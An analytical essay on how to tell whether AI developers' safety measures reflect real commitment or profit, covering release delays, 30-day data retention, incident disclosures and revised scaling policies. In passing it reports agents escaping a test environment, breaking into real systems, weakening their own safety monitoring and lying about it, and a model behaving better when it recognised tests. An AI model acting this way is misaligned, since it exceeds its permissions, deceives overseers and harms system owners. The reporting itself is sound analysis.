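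Interpretability may also help to reduce made-up answers. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude declined by default to answer a question about a person, unless the name activated a part of the model that responds to familiar names. When a name was familiar but Claude had little other information about the person, it sometimes made up the rest. Investors see a market for this research. Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million that year from investors including Anthropic.

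Other uses target models that might deceive their developers. In 2024, Anthropic researchers located patterns inside a version of Claude that corresponded to ideas such as deception and power-seeking, and changed its behavior by strengthening or weakening them. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed the patterns associated with recognizing a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that it had behaved better partly because it recognized the tests.

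No customer had asked for that experiment, and its result made the product look slightly worse, so it is better evidence of commitment than a cheaper screening system. But both kinds of work use the same staff and methods, so the size of an interpretability budget does not show which kind it funds. A team might spend $10 million on probes that save $60 million in computing, and another $30 million on detecting deception, which brings in $5 million by making recruiting easier. The team makes money overall, but a profit-seeking developer would still close the deception project, because keeping it open loses $25 million.

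A change in research direction can be just as ambiguous. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on a popular technique for identifying concepts inside a model, after finding that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests. Both a manager interested only in cheap safeguards and a safety researcher who wanted methods that worked would have made that choice.

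### How much goes into safety research

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) puts solving the technical problems of AI safety first among the five goals by which the company judges its progress. A company can state a goal without acting on it, so the resources it commits to the goal are more informative.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI systems used about 12%. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

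A single week may not be typical, since a large training run would reduce the share of computing that goes to safety. Computing is also only part of the cost. Studying a finished model can take many expensive researchers and relatively few chips, so safety work that uses 6% of the computing could employ a much larger share of the staff.

The answer also depends on what counts as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary of capabilities work too fuzzy to classify every activity perfectly. They propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, partly because companies could otherwise relabel their activities. At Anthropic, for example, the alignment team studies the risks of AI models but also develops Claude's persona, according to Anthropic's *Alignment*, and customers pay for a pleasant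 and consistent persona.

Publication counts have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Research* lists 50 posts from the alignment team, 39 from the team that tests for dangerous abilities and 35 from the interpretability team. The totals show sustained work in all three areas, but not how much it cost or how much of it also improved Claude.

OpenAI's best-known figure comes from its July 2023 pledge to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have become a smaller share of the company's computing power as its capacity grew. If capacity grows tenfold, 20% of the original amount is 2% of the new total.

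OpenAI also lost many of its safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people were still working on the safety of highly advanced AI, down from around 30. That figure is now old, and it came from someone who had left because of his concerns. It can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, which measures computing rather than staff and dates from two years later. Without matching figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the 6% does not show whether Anthropic spends more than a profit-seeking developer would in its position.

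Some safety research is also becoming very cheap. Delaney and colleagues expected AI to assist with more of it, and in April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-powered agents investigated whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

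Because the project costs only $18,000, running it is weak evidence of how much a developer would sacrifice for safety. But a developer that calls a danger serious and won't spend that much to study it can't credibly give cost as the reason.

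## Release delays, monitoring rules and disclosures that cost sales

A developer can lose sales when it keeps a finished model off the market, stores customers' conversations for a month or admits that its agents broke into someone's computers. Customers notice these measures, whereas they may never notice a cheap safety experiment. The risk to sales makes them more promising evidence of commitment than refusal training, but they can also bring returns that are easy to overlook.

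### Four questions to ask of a safety measure

Outsiders rarely have the figures to calculate what a measure costs a developer, but they can get a rough idea by asking four questions:

1. Who pays the developer for the measure, whether through extra sales, higher prices, cheaper recruitment or better terms from investors?
2. What loss does the measure help the developer avoid, such as a lawsuit, a government ban or a scandal?
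3. Does the law require it?
4. Does a profit-seeking rival do it too?

The first two questions concern the commercial return. If a monitoring program costs $50 million a year, brings in $20 million of extra profit from customers and is expected to save $10 million in lawsuit costs, its net cost is $20 million. The other two help establish the commercial baseline. If the law requires the whole program, or if rivals that care only about profit run similar ones, the developer has probably done no more than its market requires.

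A safety measure does well on this test if customers don't pay for it, it mainly protects outsiders, no law requires it and competitors do without it. Refusal training does badly because customers pay for it, it prevents lawsuits and every leading developer does it.

A rival's conduct is the least reliable of these clues, because nobody can be certain that the rival cares only about profit. Its market may also differ, so the best comparison is with a rival that has similar products and customers.

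Anthropic's safety policy now depends partly on what its rivals do. In February 2026, The Next Web reported, the company dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model before it had adequate safeguards. The new policy requires it only to match its competitors on safety. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." A promise to match competitors is weak evidence of commitment to safety, since a profit-seeking developer would often do the same. Anthropic's actions beyond that promise are better evidence.

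### The first Claude, held back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. In *Decoding Intentions*, CSET interprets the delay as a costly signal of restraint. By waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic gave up possible revenue but avoided starting a race to release chatbots. CSET classes this as an installment cost because the loss grew while Claude stayed off the market.

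Nobody paid Anthropic to wait, and no law required it to. The delay did help it avoid an embarrassing launch like Meta's in November 2022, when Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. But Anthropic was then little known and had few customers to lose, so it had less to fear from embarrassment than Meta did.

Google, a large rival, also kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google's managers were worried about the company's reputation. Google also had a very profitable search business to protect, which gave it a commercial reason for caution that Anthropic lacked. Its example shows that a profit-seeking company might delay a chatbot, but it does not explain why Anthropic did.

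The main weakness of the 2022 delay as evidence is that Anthropic could not have known how much it was giving up. Before ChatGPT, few people expected a chatbot to attract 100 million users within months. Being first turned out to be very valuable, but a developer that expected to forgo only a modest business would not have needed much commitment to wait. The cost was much clearer from December 2022 onward, though it is unclear whether Anthropic spent the remaining months holding Claude back on principle or simply getting it ready to sell.

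The delay does show some concern about starting a race. Anthropic did not use it for publicity at the time and explained the decision only in March 2023, shortly before Claude's release.

Anthropic's restraint in 2022 did not last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a policy change. If the essay is right, Anthropic's leaders either changed their minds or found that restraint had become too expensive. Either would be a reason not to treat the 2022 delay as evidence about Anthropic today.

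### Mythos Preview and the nine weeks before Fable

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too powerful for public release. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades. According to The Next Web, an early version also escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and emailed the researcher supervising it. Anthropic gave about 50 vetted partners access through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing such vulnerabilities before attackers could use them.

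Anthropic widened the program on June 2 to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). A week later it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. When a user asks Fable about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

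The public therefore waited nine weeks. Anthropic warned investors in its securities filing that delaying models could slow gains in their capabilities. It also disclosed that models less than six months old had brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. A model delayed by nine weeks loses about a third of those six high-revenue months if rivals catch up when expected.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million. Its newest models must therefore have earned at least $147 million a day. A day's delay would cost far less, because most customers would keep paying for an older model. If a new model raised that daily revenue by 10%, nine weeks without it would cost about $930 million at the third quarter's scale, before subtracting the expense of running it. The loss in the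 spring was probably smaller, since Anthropic was a smaller business then.

Withholding Mythos might have cost Anthropic close to nothing if it didn't have enough chips. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) shared the company's concerns about misuse but thought it probably lacked the computing power to offer Mythos widely. Suppose a chip earns $10 an hour running an older model and $12 an hour running Mythos. Withholding Mythos then costs the company $12 for every hour it could have sold on idle chips, but only $2 an hour if every chip is already busy with paying customers.

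Some of Anthropic's later conduct fits this explanation. Fable cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, which suggests that the model had become cheaper to run. In the third quarter, Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, although it "costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic probably would not have done that if it had chips to spare. But the purchases came after Fable's release and do not show how many chips Anthropic had in April.

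Publicity may also have offset some of the cost. Calling a model too dangerous to sell draws attention to its abilities, and Anthropic was less than two months from filing confidentially for a share sale. It could also use Mythos for its own research while competitors could not buy access to it and study its answers. These benefits make a delay less costly for the leading developer than for one trying to catch up. Anthropic said in June that other companies might have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, so it could wait nine weeks and still be ahead.

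None of this fully explains the safeguards that came with Fable. A developer waiting only for chips could have sold the unrestricted model once it had enough. Anthropic instead blocked some requests from legitimate security researchers and biologists, who got answers from a weaker model. It had commercial reasons, including the risk of lawsuits and of a government ban like the one that followed three days later. Still, Anthropic forecast that some rivals would release comparable models without similar safeguards. If that forecast was sincere, Anthropic believed it was doing more than the market would require of those rivals.

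The delay is moderate evidence of commitment, and a longer one would be stronger evidence. Anthropic may soon face another test. In its amended filing of November 2, it said that its models "may imminently" speed up AI research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy. Rijo says meeting that threshold would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules required Anthropic to hold back a model while a rival sold an equally good one, and Anthropic had chips to spare, neither a chip shortage nor a comfortable lead could explain the delay.

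### Why Fable's maker wanted to keep conversations

With Fable, Anthropic introduced a condition that it would store all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud service. Some of its best customers disliked this. Until then, many businesses had used Claude with *zero data retention*, which means the provider deletes requests and answers after processing them.

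Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains the safety reason for the rule. An attacker can split a harmful project into many innocent-looking tasks spread across several sessions and accounts. For example, the attacker might make separate requests for an explanation of how a company's login page works, a program that tries passwords, and help moving files. A filter that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect them. Software that can review a month of traffic may detect that the same person made all three.

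Stored records also help detect accounts taken over with stolen passwords. A criminal using an employee's account looks like a legitimate customer in any single conversation, but the account's behavior may change abruptly from one week to the next. Anthropic said it had seen such account takeovers, as well as attacks in which AI agents did damage on their own.

Anthropic promised not to train new models on the stored data or use it for anything except safety. But in a discussion that lebovic started, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one programmer pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases." The programmer added that with a programming agent, "all traffic" could amount to a company's entire codebase. Forrester warned that safety monitoring was now closely linked to the possibility of governments seeing customer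 data. As long as a supplier keeps records, its customers cannot be sure that nobody will demand them.

Anthropic soon lost customers because of the objections. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, and banks, health care companies and law firms found they could not adopt them, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A bank that lets a supplier hold its data may have to notify every client, rewrite contracts and audit the supplier's storage. Some rules also control who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, so a bank or hospital could not easily let Anthropic's staff review a suspicious conversation.

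Judging by Anthropic's own sales material, these were the customers who care most about security. They wanted their data protected, but the rule was largely meant to protect other people from misuse of the model. The two kinds of safety conflicted, and the customers were paying only for the protection of their data.

Anthropic discusses the retention problem in its securities filing. Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, along with disappointing models, a strong competing model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip. Revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by about 144% the quarter before. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the same slowdown. The retention rule probably explains only a small part of it, but even a 1% reduction in third-quarter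 sales would have cost Anthropic about $170 million.

The four questions give a better result here than they did for the Mythos delay. The monitoring gave customers some protection from stolen passwords, but many would rather have gone without it. Anthropic reduced its risk of being blamed for a serious attack. The European and Californian safety laws require large developers to manage catastrophic risks, but not to store conversations for a month. OpenAI had long offered zero retention to eligible business customers, so a company that disliked Anthropic's terms had an alternative.

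Anthropic may have underestimated the reaction, in which case it did not knowingly accept the whole loss. But it had sold to banks and hospitals for years and must have expected some of them to object.

### Moving the records to the customer

In September, together with Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a way to keep the monitoring without holding the data. It had developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. EFS has three parts, and customers can choose which of them to use:

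- The customer can keep the records of its conversations in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
- It can encrypt them with keys that it controls.
- It can insist on fully automated review, so that no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds something, it alerts the customer, whose own staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, as saying that the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

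Before the launch, Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that this kind of arrangement lets customers hold the records but still requires them to be kept, so it does not restore zero retention. That requirement helps catch attackers, because the software can still search the records for patterns.

EFS may still protect outsiders less well than the original rule. If the person misusing Claude works for the customer, the alert goes to their employer, which might prefer to handle it quietly. An attack that uses accounts at several companies could also be harder to detect when each company holds its own records, unless Anthropic's software can combine its findings across them.

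Developing EFS is weak evidence of commitment, because it removed an obstacle to sales. A profit-seeking developer that needed a monitoring system for legal or political reasons would also have wanted EFS. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls OpenAI's version Private Safety Processing. Two close competitors adopted much the same arrangement within weeks, which suggests that monitoring with customer-held records is now close to the commercial baseline for this class of model.

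Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until EFS was ready. EFS reached public beta only in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*; Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). So for at least eight weeks, some customers could use these models without the stored records that Anthropic had called necessary for effective detection. The 30-day rule still applied to everyone else.

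Regulated companies are less likely than anonymous users to attack anyone, and Anthropic could still screen each of their requests as it arrived, so it goes too far to say that Anthropic gave up the safeguard as soon as it became expensive. If the exemption brought in $200 million of profit and raised the expected harm to outsiders by $50 million, even a developer that valued outsiders' losses as highly as its own would have granted it. But thieves can steal passwords from a bank, as Anthropic had pointed out, and a developer that thought the danger greater would have made its customers wait. The episode suggests that Anthropic was willing to lose a limited amount of sales for the sake of monitoring.

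### Admitting that agents misbehave

Developers have also begun to publish cases in which their agents did things nobody wanted. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by October 16, 2026, most from May or June. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Such reports help other developers and potential victims, but can frighten customers and give lawyers material for lawsuits.

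Whether an incident report shows commitment depends on whether it was voluntary, how quickly it came and whether the facts would have come out anyway. Suppose publishing an incident would cost a developer $20 million in sales, and being caught hiding it would cost $100 million. A profit-seeking developer will publish if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. If the chance is 60%, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $60 million, so publishing saves an expected $40 million. If the chance is 5%, hiding it has an expected cost of only $5 million, so a developer that publishes anyway gives up an expected $15 million.

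Information Age reported in November that one of OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called it "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. Telling the victim about three months late is little evidence of commitment, unless OpenAI had only just discovered the breach. The facts might also have emerged without OpenAI's help, because an agent that breaks into someone else's system leaves traces that the owner may find.

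OpenAI's report of October 20 is more impressive. It described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied what it had done, ABC News reported. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The account made OpenAI look less in control of its technology, and outsiders would have had little chance of noticing the misbehavior because it happened inside the company. An employee could still have leaked it, and California requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, though that is different from telling the public.

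Anthropic's July incidents resemble the Australian case because the models reached real systems whose owners might have found out. Over the following month, the company described changes to its security and said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. Inviting a reviewer who may publish unwelcome findings is harder to explain commercially than the first announcement. The report that Mythos had escaped its test environment is weaker evidence, because Anthropic released it while announcing Mythos as an extraordinarily capable model, and the escape made that claim more convincing.

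The number of cases a developer publishes is a poor measure of its honesty, because outsiders don't know how many it found. A developer with 19 reports could have published all of its cases or one in ten. It may also monitor its agents more closely than a rival that has published none. Outsiders would learn more if each developer set a rule in advance for which incidents it would publish and how soon.

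### Laws, grants and shared investments

Several developers support binding regulation that would limit what they can do. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the US government block risky training. Anthropic will not adopt most of these restraints alone. Mowshowitz interprets its securities filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will accept the other restraints only if they apply to the whole industry.

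A developer may sincerely support a law requiring a safeguard that it would not adopt alone. Suppose the safeguard costs each developer $100 million, and a developer that adopts it alone loses another $300 million in sales to its rivals. A developer willing to give up $150 million for the safeguard would refuse to adopt it alone, which would cost $400 million, but would support a law, which would cost it only $100 million. A profit-seeking developer would normally oppose the law.

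The large developer would support the law, however, if compliance drove smaller companies out of the market and brought it $120 million of new profit, because the law would then pay for itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this accusation when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported. The details of a proposal help to show whether it is meant to hurt smaller competitors. That motive is hard to see in rules that apply only to the few largest developers, and more plausible when rules require every company to hire expensive auditors. A developer also risks little by speaking in favor of a law that is unlikely to pass.

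Grants to outside researchers bring in less money than most safety work, because the developer does not own the results. They still win goodwill and introduce the company to people it might hire. The grants have also been small. In 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million for research on controlling very capable AI, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started a safety fund of just over $10 million with help from philanthropists. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes. Its accounts for the same quarter also include a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for its program to match employees' donations. That program helps to keep staff who care about charity, and the gifts need not go to AI safety, so the charge cannot simply count as safety spending.

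The largest sum is for a partnership on evaluating AI, in which Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion. It does poorly on the first of the four questions. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt new technology, and those businesses want proof that an AI system works before they rely on it. Better evaluations could therefore help sell both Claude and Accenture's advice. The tests may also make AI safer, but a profit-seeking company could invest $1 billion in a service that it expected to sell for more. The two companies also only expect to invest this money, so they could back out more easily than if they had already spent it.

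| Measure | Likely return | Remaining net cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of the first Claude, 2022–23 | Less risk of a bad launch | Probably modest when Anthropic decided, very large in hindsight | Few people foresaw the demand for chatbots |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Publicity, a research lead, fewer attacks to answer for | Anywhere from little to hundreds of millions of dollars | Anthropic may have lacked the chips to sell it widely |
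| Safeguards on Fable | Less risk of lawsuits and bans | Some lost use by biologists and security researchers | Government pressure might have required them anyway |
| 30-day retention for Fable | Detection of stolen passwords, less blame for attacks | Lost or delayed sales to regulated companies | Anthropic may not have expected so many objections |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Regained sales | Engineering costs, probably repaid | OpenAI introduced a similar system first |
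| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Credit for candor, smaller scandals later | Small for break-ins, larger for failures inside the company | Nobody knows how many cases it left out |
| Anthropic's incident reports | The same, plus proof of capability for Mythos | Some embarrassment and legal risk | The owners of the systems might have found out |
| Support for binding regulation | Rivals bear the same costs | Possibly large if a strict law passes | The law may hurt competitors more |
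| Grants to outside researchers | Goodwill and recruitment | Most of the grant, but the grants are small | Too cheap to reveal much |
| Partnership with Accenture | Sales of Claude and of evaluation services | Possibly none | Customers may pay for all of it |

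## Whether motive matters while safety is profitable

A teenager who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts gets the same help whether the developer trained it to respond well out of concern or to avoid a lawsuit. If motive makes as little difference in most safety work, outsiders could ask how to make more of it profitable instead of asking what developers care about.

### The case for relying on self-interest

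Self-interest is a more common motive than conviction, and it tends to last longer. A developer that doesn't care about strangers will still pay for safety work that raises its profit, and will keep paying after its founders leave. When OpenAI closed its team for controlling highly capable AI, it kept training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, because the product would have been very hard to sell without that training.

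Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, wants to extend this logic by having investors fund safety because they expect a return. He is a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, and his Safe AI Fund backs companies that sell safety tools. One proves to customers where in the world an AI model is running, and another defends small businesses against cyberattacks. Ralston points out that cybersecurity is now a $300 billion industry and that people trust the internet with their money because of it. He also cites air travel, which about five billion passengers a year use without hesitation. He stands to gain if customers buy these tools, which is the kind of incentive he wants investors to have.

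Air travel is a weaker example of profit-driven safety than it seems, because governments also certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes. A crash also kills the airline's own customers, whereas someone who dies from a virus designed with AI may never have bought anything from the developer. Ralston accepts that the most serious dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions."

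### The race to the top

Anthropic has a theory of how one careful company can make its competitors more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company set out "to make safety something on which AI companies compete," which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that this means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and letting competition spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

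Amodei's main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. A profit-seeking rival would react the same way. If a practice costs $20 million a year and its absence drives away ten researchers worth $3 million each, copying it saves a net $10 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but worries that candidates may praise a practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

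Anthropic's best evidence is its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework for catastrophic risks that it introduced in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research center GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks and trace parts of the Californian, New York and European rules to them.

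Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. It based its policy on an approach that Paul Christiano and the nonprofit ARC Evals, now METR, were developing. Governments also pressed for frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Still, Anthropic went first, and its rivals had a working model to copy.

If the race to the top succeeds, developers' motives become harder to infer. Once every leading developer has copied a safety practice, a profit-seeking developer would keep it too, so the practice no longer helps distinguish developers by motive. People who care only about results should still welcome the spread of the practice.

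### When motive starts to matter

Motive predicts what a developer will do when safety stops being profitable. Suppose a developer faces 100 safety decisions. Ninety-nine are profitable, and each prevents $10 million of harm, for a total of $990 million. The last loses money but would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point, preventing an expected $5 billion of harm. A profit-seeking developer would get 99% of the decisions right and still leave most of the expected harm in place.

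The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Customers pay little to protect strangers, and courts cannot collect more than a developer owns, so developers have the least financial incentive to reduce the worst risks. A long record of profitable safety work therefore gives little assurance about how a developer will handle those risks.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy comes close to a test, because the company was reconsidering a promise that might soon have become very expensive.

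In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI safety levels, loosely modeled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. The policy required stronger protection against theft and misuse for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. Anthropic added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

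Anthropic weakened this position well before 2026. Williams and Freund found that the first policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to admit the overall level of risk and urge the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote on page 13, while the first page still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

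In the same 2025 revision, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its next level of security protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with access to the systems that hold its models. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before it first had to meet it, later that month.

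Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and grade itself publicly against a list of safety goals. Its most demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

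In two situations, Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

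| Version | Anthropic's promise | How rivals could change it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause or delay if safeguards fall behind | Only in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | The same, though faster interim safeguards could avoid a pause | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards and publish risk reports and goals | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |

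Neither situation covers a careless competitor that is close behind. Commercial pressure to continue would be strongest then, and Anthropic has not promised to stop. It also pledges to try to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a model in the meantime. By July 8, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times, and the July version still had an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

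### Two readings of the change

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected to unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead." He also told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone," according to Futurism. Anthropic made the same argument at greater length in the policy, saying that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

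Anthropic gave other reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the US government had become less interested in regulation. The think tank RAND said the strongest level of security it described was "currently not possible." Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered a pause.

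Critics think Anthropic kept the commitment only until it became a disadvantage. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served it. She called the revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business."

Khlaaf's explanation fits poorly with what Anthropic did two days later, when it refused the Pentagon's terms and put far more business at risk than the contract was worth. But the critics' main point still holds. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen," which means it withdrew the promise before ever having to pause because of it. It kept the safeguards it had managed to introduce at what it called reasonable cost and gave up the obligation that might have cost much more. Both a profit-seeking developer and a committed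 one that believed Kaplan's argument would have done the same.

Public commitments are supposed to be believable because breaking them is embarrassing. Anthropic accepted the embarrassment, which suggests that it expected keeping the promise to be worse. Williams and Freund report that some people now trust its commitments less. Williams and Freund were also unhappy with the revision at first, but they came to see it more favorably because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also recognized that the world had lost a credible signal, since an actual pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

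The most useful part of their analysis concerns promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of especially capable models. Competition explains why a developer would not pause alone, but it does not explain why Anthropic set no minimum safety budget. The lack of a minimum budget therefore supports the critics more than the lack of a pause does, although a company committed to safety might also want to keep its budget flexible.

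### The same clause at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier, in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 and stated that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

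All three developers therefore reserved the right to do less if their rivals did less. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. Anthropic attracted more criticism, partly because it had promised more. But companies with quite different reputations for safety wrote much the same exception, so we can infer little about any of them from it.

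### Why a committed developer might avoid sacrifices

A committed developer may refuse to give up profit because it thinks its success makes the world safer. Suppose the leading model would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster if a careful developer built it, and a 3% chance if a careless rival did. The careful developer is 70% likely to stay ahead. Pausing for a year would let it make its own model perfectly safe but would reduce its chance of staying ahead to 20%.

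Without the pause, the overall chance of disaster is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3%, or 1.6%. With the pause, it is 0.8 × 3%, or 2.4%. The careful developer should keep going even if pausing cost it nothing.

This reasoning works for any rival whose model carries a risk above 1.4%, so the developer only has to believe that its rival is somewhat more dangerous than itself. Most companies would easily believe that, and a profit-seeking one would gladly say it.

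The calculation also assumes that the careful developer's presence does not make its rival hurry. If competition raised the rival's risk to 5%, and a pause let it fall to 2%, overall risk would be 2.2% without the pause and 1.6% with it. Amodei acknowledges this problem, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, which does more harm than good if those practices are still inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can improve its rivals' practices without being in the lead.

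If committed developers often avoid losses on purpose, a developer's failure to accept any is weak evidence of bad faith. An observer might start out thinking a developer is 50% likely to be committed. If 80% of committed developers and 2% of profit-seeking ones would accept a large loss for safety within a few years, the observer's estimate should fall to about 17% when this developer does not. If only 10% of committed developers would accept such a loss, because the rest are protecting their position, the estimate should fall only to about 48%. Accepting the loss would still raise the estimate to about 83% in that case.

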